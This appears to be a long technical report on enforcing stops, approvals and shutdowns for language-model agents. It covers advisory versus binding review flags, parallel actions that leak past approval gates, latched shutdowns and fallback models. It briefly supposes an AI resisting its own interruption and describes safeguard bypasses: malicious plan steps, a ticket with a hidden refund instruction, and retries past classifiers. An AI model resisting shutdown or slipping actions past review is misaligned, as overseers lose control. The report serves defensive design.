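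Other work also suggests that agents often decide for themselves when they have finished. Of 17 frameworks that *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) selected for coverage, 13 normally end a task on a signal from the model, such as a reply without tool calls. Only three use a signal that the surrounding software controls. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent only request permission to finish, and that a deterministic program check the request against the task's requirements and a fixed ledger of evidence.

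### Flags that nothing enforces

Many agents have a review step in which a model criticizes the current plan. Wang separates the probability *p_d* that this review flags a malicious step from the probability *p_e* that the controlling software then halts. If nothing acts on the flag, *p_e* is close to zero, so a better reviewer makes the log more accurate but stops almost no malicious steps.

Wang inspected the code of two frameworks, AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16. Both stopped when they reached a limit on rounds or when the agent signalled that it had finished. Neither had a built-in setting that stopped the agent on a safety flag. Unless developers wrote their own code to act on a critic's warning, it became more text for the next round. These are old versions, and AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, succeeded by Microsoft Agent Framework.

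To measure the effect, Wang inserted malicious steps into agents' plans, reinserted them after each revision, and varied only whether a flag was advisory or binding, meaning that it aborted the run. Pooled across models, the attacks succeeded in 48.3 per cent of runs with advisory flags and 10.8 per cent with binding ones. Binding flags also halted four of 250 runs on harmless tasks, each time because the reviewer mistook cautious wording in the plan for a safety concern. In simulated versions of the frameworks, making flags binding reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 24 per cent for AutoGen and from 83 to 31 per cent for LangChain.

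The attacker in these tests could write directly into the plan. Attacks that arrived through a tool's output succeeded in only 1.8 per cent of runs, even with advisory flags, so the larger figures apply only to systems where an outsider can alter the plan.

Wang's preprint also gives a formula for the minimum attack success rate, 1 − *p_d* × *p_e*. Using the preprint's estimate of 0.71 for *p_d*, the minimum would be 100 per cent without enforcement and 29 per cent with it. Both measured rates are lower, so the formula cannot be a lower bound for this experiment. It assumes that every attack succeeds unless the review stops it, but many attacks failed even without enforcement. Multiplying the 48.3 per cent that succeeded without enforcement by the 29 per cent that the review would miss gives about 14 per cent, which is closer to the measured rate with enforcement.

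Software must also be able to recognize a flag in order to enforce it. On tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of attack tests, enforcement reduced successful attacks on Grok-4 only from 76.8 to 47.3 per cent, because the model's reviews rarely contained a flag that the software could recognize. The check failed open, meaning that runs without a recognizable flag were allowed to continue.

### Actions that continue during a pause

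Current frameworks have controls meant to hold back actions, including human approval, cancellation and timeouts. *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether they do. It divides the expected behaviour into four clauses.

| Clause | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1, approval | No gated action executes between the pause and the decision | Violated in all five frameworks with an approval gate |
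| B2, rejection | A rejected action never executes | Violated in the same five |
| B3, resumption | Each action executes at most once | Violated in LangGraph and LangGraph.js; three others passed |
| B4, cancellation and timeout | No action takes effect after the caller has observed the stop | Violated in some form in all six |

The six frameworks are LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval gate to test.

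Each test is a small program that exercises a single control without using a language model. It adds an entry to a log at the moment an action would take effect. The researcher defined what counts as a violation beforehand, so each test has a yes-or-no result. Because the program always proposes the same actions, a violation must come from how the framework handles them.

The most serious violation occurs when a framework runs several branches of work at once. Suppose the payment agent proposes a payment and, in parallel, an e-mail telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework suspends only the payment's branch for approval, so the e-mail goes out while the reviewer assumes that the whole run is waiting. Rejecting the payment faster would not help, because the e-mail is sent within the same step, before the framework returns control to anyone who could make a decision.

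A further test on LangGraph used 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 parallel actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request executed during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps executed during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a related choice about when a harness checks for a stop. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can still start after the stop. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this but requires more checks.

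A framework that pauses only one branch can either run consequential actions one at a time, which loses the speed of parallel work, or let some actions from other branches take effect during the pause. To avoid both problems, it needs a component, inside or outside the framework, that holds each action until there is a verdict on it, whatever order the scheduler uses.

### How often models trigger the leak

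The model-free tests show that the leak is possible but not how often an agent would cause it. *Stop Means Stop* therefore ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. Actions leaked during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every time a model proposed the risky combination, the action bypassed the check. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test program put the approval request and the consequential action in separate branches. The experiment measures how often models propose the combination on three tasks known to provoke it. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

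The researcher also examined 431 turns of more ordinary work, in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines that other researchers had written. In 71 of these turns, the model proposed at least one action that would need approval, but it never combined such an action with a harmless lookup. Claude always proposed such actions one at a time, while GPT-4o proposed two or more together in nine of its 52 turns of this kind. The preprint therefore calls the gap latent in everyday work.

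Whether a model works one step at a time depends on the task, however. When the researcher gave GPT-4o five tasks that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both together in all 500 runs. Tasks with several actions are not unusual, since 60 of 165 reference solutions in τ-bench contain at least two changes. An attacker can also get a model to issue actions together. A support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund did this in 121 of 400 runs across four models, and the refund executed during the pause each time.

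There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The preprint collected 13 public reports of failures in these controls, but none describes an action that ran in parallel while someone was deciding on an approval. Users may not notice when this happens, or they may blame the tool, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### A gate in a separate process

The preprint's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. A wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if the answer is "release". SoundGate identifies each action by the run it belongs to and a key, such as an invoice number. It applies these tests in order:

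1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise, it releases it.

Suppose session 17 submits a payment for invoice 4711. SoundGate holds it until someone in finance approves, then releases it. If the session restarts and submits the payment again, SoundGate rejects the duplicate. This works only if the wrapper uses the same key for both attempts, because a second attempt with a new key would count as a new payment.

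SoundGate enforces the order of decisions and actions, but it doesn't enforce the payment rules themselves. It would release a payment to the wrong account if someone approved it, so the company would still need to compare the account number with the register.

No action leaked in any of the 1,200 runs repeated with SoundGate. It also let legitimate work through, releasing all 20 changes that the agent submitted in 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval. It added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Twenty episodes are too few to detect a small effect on how often the agent completes its tasks.

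SoundGate took about 53 microseconds to handle a typical request when it kept its state only in memory. It took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved each decision to disk before answering, which it must do for its refusals to survive a crash. At 11 milliseconds each, checking the payment company's 10,000 proposals would add less than two minutes of waiting a day in total. In a test with three copies and a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, the median time rose to 21.5 milliseconds.

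The preprint uses several kinds of formal verification on SoundGate. One proof covers a simplified model of its decision logic when requests arrive one at a time. A model checker explored all 74.8 million states of a small concurrent version, and a further proof extended the main safety conditions to any number of runs and keys. Another tool checked the actual program for errors when two threads compete. The researcher also ran 12 million random operations on both the program and the model and found no difference.

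This work uncovered two mistakes. An early version could release the same action twice if the agent resubmitted it with the approval requirement switched off. It could also record an action as rejected after releasing it.

The proofs apply to a model of the program, and the evidence that the program matches this model comes from testing, not proof. They do not cover the programming language's standard library, the operating system or the software that keeps several copies in agreement. They also do not establish that a person will decide wisely, or decide at all. Most importantly, they assume complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the check.

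### Paths outside the gate

SoundGate's guarantees cover only the actions submitted to it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool can still act during a pause. The preprint acknowledges this objection and describes finding every relevant tool in a large codebase as the main burden of adopting the gate. Ng and colleagues' runtime contract has the same limitation, since a harness cannot block actions that bypass it.

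A program that scans the code for unwrapped tools can find some omissions, but it misses tools that the software selects while running and calls inside third-party code. On Linux, an administrator can create a stronger barrier by restricting the process that runs the tools so that it can reach only the gate's network address. When the researcher tried this with the five Python frameworks, each passed its tests, and the operating system refused an outside connection from an unwrapped tool.

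Network restrictions do not stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, but further Linux controls can. In a test, an unwrapped tool could write to a file, open a local connection to another program and use shared memory when unconfined, but could do none of these when confined.

With these restrictions, a forgotten wrapper causes an error instead of an unapproved action, and the company will probably notice the mistake the first time someone uses the tool. The restrictions work only if the operating system is secure and someone has restricted every channel that matters. They also cannot replace the gate, because an operating system that permits connections to the bank cannot distinguish an approved payment from a rejected one.

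### Between the check and the effect

An action can pass through the gate and still rely on a check that is out of date. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) illustrates it with an app that helps a user, Oma, renew her passport. The app checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "result = passed" remains in the agent's context. It is still true of the earlier draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the edited one.

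In the formal account, a system may act on a claim only if its evidence is current, it has the necessary authority and the proposed change is acceptable. The app must therefore check the edited draft instead of relying on the old result. It should look for the edit in the full record of events, because the selection of messages sent to the model may omit it.

Alglave and Cousot also prove that a gate can accept exactly the right cases only if its observations distinguish every pair of situations that require different decisions. Suppose the gate can read only the message "result = passed", which is the same whether or not Oma has edited the draft. The two situations require opposite decisions, so a gate that never wrongly accepts must refuse in both, even when the draft is still valid. A version number for the draft would be enough here, provided that every edit changes it.

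The proof assumes that developers have correctly described the possible situations and the rules of the application. The passport example is a small, fully specified case checked by computer, so it does not show how well the method would work on a large system.

Some coding agents already use a simple form of this protection. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks changes to any file the agent has not read in the current session. It also compares a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to detect whether another program has changed the file since the agent read it.

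For the payment gate, the final comparison that EBL-Core requires just before an action takes effect serves the same purpose. Something can still change in the short time between that comparison and the bank's acceptance of the order, and only a check that the bank makes as part of accepting the order can catch it.

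## Choosing what happens when output fails the check

After the gate blocks the €31,800 payment, the agent still has the forged e-mail in its context, the genuine invoice is still unpaid, and 199 other sessions are running. The company has to decide in advance how much else the gate should stop. The table lists seven responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | For the €31,800 payment | What it prevents | What it leaves running | When it fails |
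|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | The gate blocks the order | This payment | The session, with the forged e-mail in its context | The agent makes the same mistake in another form |
| Allow another attempt | The gate gives its reason and accepts a new proposal | This version of the payment | The session, now with a hint about the rules | One of the attempts finds a gap in the check |
| Substitute a safe output | The gate inserts the account number from the register | Payment to the fraudster | The session, and payment of the invoice | The register is wrong |
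| Hand over to a simpler controller | A fixed program pays only recurring invoices to registered accounts | Any further payment by the agent | Routine payments | The program takes over too late or cannot handle the case |
| Pause for a human | The order waits for the finance department | Payment before a decision | Other sessions, and possibly parallel actions in this one | The reviewer is away or approves without looking |
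| End the session | The gate stops this session | Anything further from this session | The other 199 sessions | Other sessions have read the same e-mail |
| Shut down the service | The gate stops all 200 sessions | Every payment by the agent | Payments that employees make by hand | The stop itself causes harm |

The company can combine these. It might refuse the payment, end the session and ask a person to investigate.

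Substitution requires particular care because the closest permitted output isn't always a suitable replacement. A filter can replace an unsafe steering angle with the closest safe one. But if a company limits payments to €50,000, replacing a €60,000 invoice payment with the closest permitted amount would pay a sum that nobody asked for.

### Where stopping is safe

Stopping is safe only if the system can reach a safe state and stay in it, so a more severe response is not always safer.

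An industrial press meets both conditions if its brake works, because the brake stops the ram and the ram can then stay at rest indefinitely. A payment queue reaches its safe state immediately, since an unsent order moves no money. But it cannot stay there forever, because suppliers eventually charge for late payment and employees need their wages on payday.

An aircraft in flight keeps moving when its control software stops, so it needs a different kind of safe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that cars and vertical take-off aircraft can come to rest in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The circling aircraft still needs working controls and is safe only while its fuel lasts.

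A process plant can stop safely, but only if its parts shut down in the right order. If a chemical reactor produces heat as it runs, the operators have to cut off the feed first and keep the coolant pumps running until the reaction has died down. Cutting power to everything at once would stop the pumps while the reactor was still producing heat, and its temperature and pressure could rise out of control. A controller therefore has to carry out the shutdown step by step, and both the controller and the pumps must keep working despite the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

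The payment service also needs to shut down in steps. If it halts between sending an order to the bank and recording it, it may send the order again after a restart. It should first reject new proposals, then find out what happened to the orders it has already sent, complete their records and stop.

### The Simplex architecture

If a system cannot simply stop, something else has to take control. In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, verified controller can take over from an advanced one that is too complex to verify.

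Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program work through a small verified component that allows it to rearrange items but not to add, change or delete them. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The ban on deleting items is essential because a list with missing items can still pass the order check.

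Commands to a machine are harder to check. Nobody may be able to tell whether one movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct, but engineers can ask whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe afterwards. The states in which it could do so form the *recoverable region*. The architecture then works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the states to which the command could lead.
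3. If all of them lie in the recoverable region, the command takes effect, even if nobody knows whether it is the best one.
4. If any of them might lie outside, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the system is well inside the region again, the advanced controller may regain control.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the region with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

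For example, suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The simple controller only brakes. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the edge of the recoverable region at this speed is 25 metres from the wall.

The monitor has to switch earlier than that. If it checks ten times a second, the advanced controller might accelerate for a tenth of a second before the next check. With an acceleration of 3 metres per second every second, the car would travel 2 metres in that time and then need almost 26 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start braking if the wall is less than about 28 metres away.

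The region is much harder to calculate for a complicated machine. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find it with mathematical functions that prove the simple controller will keep the system safe. Regions that engineers calculate in advance tend to be smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes more often than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the simple controller's manoeuvre while the machine is running and check that it ends in a known safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better when the surroundings change, but the simulation may become less accurate the further ahead it runs.

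Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. The simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747's control laws. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary one can keep it stable.

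The third step of the architecture is too permissive for individual payments, because no controller can reliably bring the money back. The gate therefore cannot let a doubtful transfer through. The recoverable region is still useful for the company's cash as a whole. Suppose the company has €900,000 and owes €850,000 in wages on Friday. The agent proposes two payments of €40,000, each of which passes every check on its own. The first leaves €860,000, but the second would leave €820,000, too little for the wages. A monitor could reject the second payment and hand over to a simple program that pays only wages until more money arrives.

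*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to vehicles. Earlier designs mainly prevented collisions and other immediate dangers. This one also tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

### Runtime assurance and shielding

*Runtime assurance* is the general term for Simplex and related methods that check a controller's commands during operation and override unsafe ones. The controller may be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9g and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

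Because the mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works, engineers can replace that controller, for instance with a newer AI model, without verifying the mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use runtime assurance.

The standards organization ASTM has turned the method into an aircraft standard, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that engineers cannot fully verify during design. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the method to Simplex and describe the edition's components from a draft. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function. These components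 need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them.

The draft also requires that, for every condition in which the complex function operates, there is a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers have to add it or exclude that condition. The published standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function. By the same rule, the payment company should not let its agent pay invoices at night if its only recovery function is a finance department that goes home at 18:00.

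*Shielding* applies runtime assurance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some errors may be dangerous, so a shield checks actions during training and replaces unsafe ones. To build a shield, designers typically need a model of the states that can follow each action. They mark the forbidden states and work backwards to find every state from which the program could no longer be sure of avoiding them. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of these states. For example, a robot that needs room to brake might have to stop well before the top of a staircase.

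### Probabilistic contracts for language-model agents

Nobody has such a model for most language-model agents. A designer could not list every reply a supplier might send to an e-mail, let alone estimate the probability of each. In their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that shielding does not carry over to these agents. They propose *probabilistic contracts* instead. Each contract states that if an assumption holds, one layer of the system will satisfy its guarantee with a certain probability.

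The first layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules before the agent acts. The second checks whether the agent has been certified to work in its current surroundings, and the third controls physical movement as it happens. Each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees.

In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The second layer finds that one room is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks only that visit. When a resident enters the corridor, the third layer makes the robot wait. The first layer can approve a plan, ask for clarification or deny it, while the other two can restrict or correct what the robot does. In serious cases they trigger a *minimal risk condition*, a planned move to a safe state.

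If the three layers satisfy their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. With 0.99 for each layer, this gives 0.97. The exact value is the product of each layer's probability of satisfying its guarantee, given that the earlier layers have satisfied theirs.

This guarantee is much weaker than a proof, which shows that no run can break a rule as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A bound of 0.97 allows failures in up to 3 per cent of runs, which would mean up to 300 failures a day if each of the payment company's 10,000 daily proposals counted as a run.

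The probabilities also have to come from observing the agent, and standard statistical methods do not apply because each step depends on the ones before it. Changing the language model requires new estimates, whereas a proof about a Simplex system still holds when the advanced controller changes. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates that are usable now.

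One of their formulas gives an upper bound on the probability that the system is safe, but they present it as a lower bound. They try to tighten their earlier bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers rely on the same model and always fail together, in 10 per cent of runs. The system is safe in 90 per cent of runs, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1. The formula is most misleading when the layers share a cause of failure, as they do here.

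The paper's claim that safe agents need all three layers is also more convincing for robots than for software. A payment agent doesn't physically move, so the third layer would have little to check.

### Substituting a weaker model

Some AI services already substitute another response instead of stopping. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

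Opus 4.8 plays the same role as the simple controller in Simplex, but the argument for its safety is different because nobody has verified that its answers are harmless. The argument is instead that a weaker model gives less help to someone who wants to cause harm, which is true only for tasks that the weaker model does less well.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the company concluded that the method had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. The result also suggests that switching to Opus 4.8 would not, by itself, have withheld the information.

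The Amazon report also led the US government to restrict foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored the service on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. By then, the fallback model was the newer Opus 5.

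Users also need to know when a weaker model has been substituted, or they may rely on its answer as if it came from the stronger one. The day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had reversed a policy of covertly limiting Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, specifies that each response names the model that produced it. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the software records this information for every answer. Even so, The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so test scores taken with them switched on can go out of date.

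Developers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves, or a refused request ends in a refusal. The refusal also stands if the fallback is overloaded, so the system fails closed. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the later version refuses materially more requests than previous Claude models, and advises customers to write software that handles refusals as a normal response.

### Another attempt or a stop

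The main argument for retrying is that many faults are transient, as Gray found in Tandem's computers. If the payment company's supplier register does not respond, the gate cannot complete its check, but the same check will probably work a few seconds later. Ending the session would delay a payment that may be valid.

Retrying is riskier when the gate has found the proposal invalid. Suppose the check misses 1 per cent of invalid outputs and the agent makes ten invalid attempts. If the attempts are independent, the check catches all ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 9.6 per cent. For a miss rate *m* and *n* attempts, the formula is:

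1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

The payment company has about five invalid proposals a day. If the gate allowed one attempt at each, it would release a wrong payment about once every 20 days. With ten invalid attempts at each, it would release one about once every two days.

The true risk depends on how the attempts are related. If the data have not changed, an agent that submits the same proposal ten times to a deterministic check gets the same result every time, so the risk stays at 1 per cent. If the agent adapts its proposals after each refusal, the risk may be well above 9.6 per cent. Feedback like that from the chemical-plant gates in *OperAItor* can help an agent correct a mistake, but it could also help an agent following a fraudster's instructions find a version that passes.

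Whether another attempt helps also depends on why the first one failed. An agent that left out an invoice number will probably include it next time, which makes the payment valid. An agent that accepted the forged e-mail as genuine may keep proposing payments to the fraudster. If it does, another attempt can pass only if the check misses the fraud.

Anthropic's fallback rules differ for technical faults and refusals. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the error goes back to the developer, whose software can try again. If a classifier refuses a request, the request goes to a different model, and for about an hour, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to that model. Anthropic says it does this to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail, but the rule also gives the user fewer chances to get past the classifier. To disrupt large-scale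 attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some kinds of refusal.

The payment company could make a similar distinction. Its gate could repeat the check when the verdict is "indeterminate", allow one correction for a missing invoice number, and end the session immediately if the account number does not match the register. If the connection fails while the gate is sending an order, the gate should confirm whether the bank has accepted the order before resending it.

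## Making a shutdown permanent and deciding who may restart

Ending the session that proposed the €31,800 payment achieves little if the agent's software can open a new one a second later and read the same forged e-mail. The stop has to last until someone has dealt with its cause. At least four measures could be called irreversible, and they differ in who can undo them and how hard that is.

### Four kinds of irreversible stop

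| Measure | How it works | What it costs to reverse | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latched shutdown | The gate stores a "stopped" mark and refuses every proposal while the mark is set | An authorized person investigates and resets the mark, perhaps within minutes | Orders already sent, and any access the agent has outside the gate |
| Revoked credentials | The bank stops accepting the company's digital key | The company obtains and installs a new key, which may take days | The agent, its other credentials, and orders the bank has accepted |
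| Destroyed key or instance | An administrator deletes the running agent and its memory, or the only key that can decrypt its data | Nobody can recover what is gone without a backup, though a new agent may take minutes to start | Backups, other instances, and orders already sent |
| Withdrawn model | The provider stops answering requests to the model | Only the provider can restore the service | The program around the model, tool calls already issued, and copies of the model that others hold |

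The agent cannot reverse a latched shutdown, but others can. The latch works like the variable "failed" in Schneider's fail-stop processor, which blocks every later write once it is true. A capable system may act to prevent its own interruption, so the latch must be outside it. The payment company must therefore keep the shutdown mark in storage that neither the agent nor its tools can change, and make sure the mark survives a restart of the gate.

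Revoking credentials stops the agent even if the gate has a fault, but it can stop too much. All 200 sessions pay through the gate's bank credentials, so revoking them would block every supplier payment, and wages too if they go through the same gate. Revocation may also take effect late, because some services issue temporary access tokens that remain valid until they expire.

Deleting an agent gives less protection against a repeated mistake than latching it does, because a new instance with the same instructions and inbox could make the mistake again. Deletion may also remove evidence that an investigator needs. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, notes that even cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs.

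A provider can also reverse the withdrawal of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. A payment company that relied on the model would have lost its agent from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a dispute it had no part in. But if its software could switch to another provider's model, the agent would have kept running. A provider also cannot withdraw a model whose files the public has already downloaded.

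### A payment already sent

None of these measures can recall a payment the bank has already accepted. Suppose the supplier register already contains the fraudster's account number, so the payment of €31,800 passes every check. The bank accepts the order at 14:00. At 14:05 the real supplier telephones, and the finance department latches all 200 sessions. The gate releases no further orders, but the money is still on its way to the fraudster. The company has to ask its bank to recover it, and whether that succeeds depends on the receiving bank and on whether the money is still in the account.

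Suppose the agent has also scheduled a payment of €9,000 to the same account for Friday. The bank has accepted this order but not yet carried it out, so it may still agree to cancel it. If the gate uses the same credentials to cancel orders as to send them, the company should cancel this one before revoking the credentials. Otherwise, it could lose the ability to stop the payment electronically.

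Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. After the model stops, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received, and shutting down the program's server does not prevent someone from starting the program elsewhere. Halting the agent at all six would not undo messages already sent, orders placed or records changed.

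### The case for a latch and the case against it

The main argument for a latch is that a faulty system should not judge whether it has recovered. If the company asked the payment agent whether it was safe to continue, the forged e-mail would still be in the agent's context, and the agent might well answer that the supplier has moved to a new bank and that the register is out of date.

A latch also prevents automatic restarts, which would give the agent repeated attempts and make a missed violation more likely. It gives an investigator time to examine the session before anything changes.

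Making a shutdown permanent can turn a spurious stop into a long outage. If the gate wrongly shuts down the whole service at 18:05 and the finance department went home at 18:00, no payment leaves until the next morning. An automatic restart might have limited the outage to a few seconds.

Frequent spurious stops also weaken the review. The classifier described earlier would catch four invalid payments a day and wrongly refuse about 100 valid ones. If every refusal latched a session and each review took ten minutes, staff would spend more than 17 hours a day on reviews. Only one stop in 26 would be justified, so an employee who reset every session without reading the record would be right about 96 per cent of the time but would release the agent after every genuine violation.

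Research on human oversight gives some reason to expect this. Perez describes how people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and how they defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Perez also cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies require.

The payment company can reduce the problem by latching only on faults that require judgment, such as a mismatched account number, and not when the register briefly fails to respond. The latch should also cover only the part of the system that could share the fault. If only one session has read the forged e-mail, the company can leave the other 199 running.

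### Resetting without restarting

Machine builders have long treated stopping, resetting and starting as separate operations. The main rules are in two international standards, ISO 13850 for emergency stops and IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment of machines. A single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and the stop overrides the machine's other functions. The device then latches, so the stop command persists after the person releases the button.

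To restart the machine, someone first has to reset the device by hand, for example by twisting the button until it springs out. The reset must not itself start the machine, which has to stay still until someone gives a separate start command. Otherwise, a worker who released the button on an industrial press could set the ram moving while a colleague was still reaching into the press.

IEC 60204-1 also distinguishes three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer for the machine. A heavy rotating drum, for example, may need power to brake, so cutting the power at once could keep it turning for longer.

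The payment gate can follow the same sequence. Suppose 40 proposals are waiting when the finance department latches the service. Clearing the latch should not release them, because some may come from the faulty session and the evidence for others may have expired. The gate should discard them or check each one again, and a session should resume only on a separate command. The person who clears the latch can then review the waiting proposals before any payment is made.

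Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements a machine's guards and does not replace them. Similarly, a latch cannot make up for a weak admissibility check, because it takes effect only after a person or the system detects a fault.

### A procedure for persistent halts

A company could let software recover from brief faults and leave lasting ones to people. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, the single-author preprint in which only a named person can resolve a lasting halt, specifies such a procedure. When the system starts, it stores a *baseline*, a fixed record of the conditions under which it admitted the agent. It then estimates how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from the baseline and compares the estimate with a threshold.

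The system may not change its own baseline while it runs. Suppose 2 per cent of the payment agent's orders go to newly registered accounts at first, and the share rises by one percentage point a week. A system that updated its baseline every week would measure a change of only one point each time, although the share would reach 28 per cent after 26 weeks. With a fixed baseline, the deviation keeps growing until it crosses the threshold.

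What happens after a halt depends on how long the deviation lasts:

1. If the drift falls back below the threshold within a set window, the halt is *transient*. A recovery loop with a limited number of attempts may resume the agent.
2. If the drift stays at or above the threshold for the whole window, the halt is *persistent*, and the system must refer it to an identified person.
3. If the recovery loop cannot clear a transient halt, that halt also goes to a person.

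The person can resume the agent once within a stated scope, permanently refuse the action, or authorize a new baseline. They sign the decision with a private key that the system does not hold. The signature covers the decision and the evidence about the halt, so nobody can alter either unnoticed. Changing the list of authorized people also requires a signed decision.

The procedure assumes that authorized people keep their keys safe, that the list of their public keys is correct, and that the software measures drift accurately. It cannot prevent someone with a valid key from signing a foolish or malicious decision. For important decisions, a company can require signatures from several people. In the preprint's tests of a two-person rule, all 2,000 attempts with only one genuine key failed.

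The main test used a simulated language model and produced 3,812 halts. The recovery loop cleared 2,012 of them, and the other 1,800 received a signed decision. A script, not a person, made these decisions based on the amount of drift. With its default settings, it resumed the agent all 1,800 times. With stricter settings, it resumed the agent 1,037 times, refused 727 times and authorized a new baseline 36 times. It authorized new baselines only for the largest deviations, which a careful reviewer might have been most reluctant to accept.

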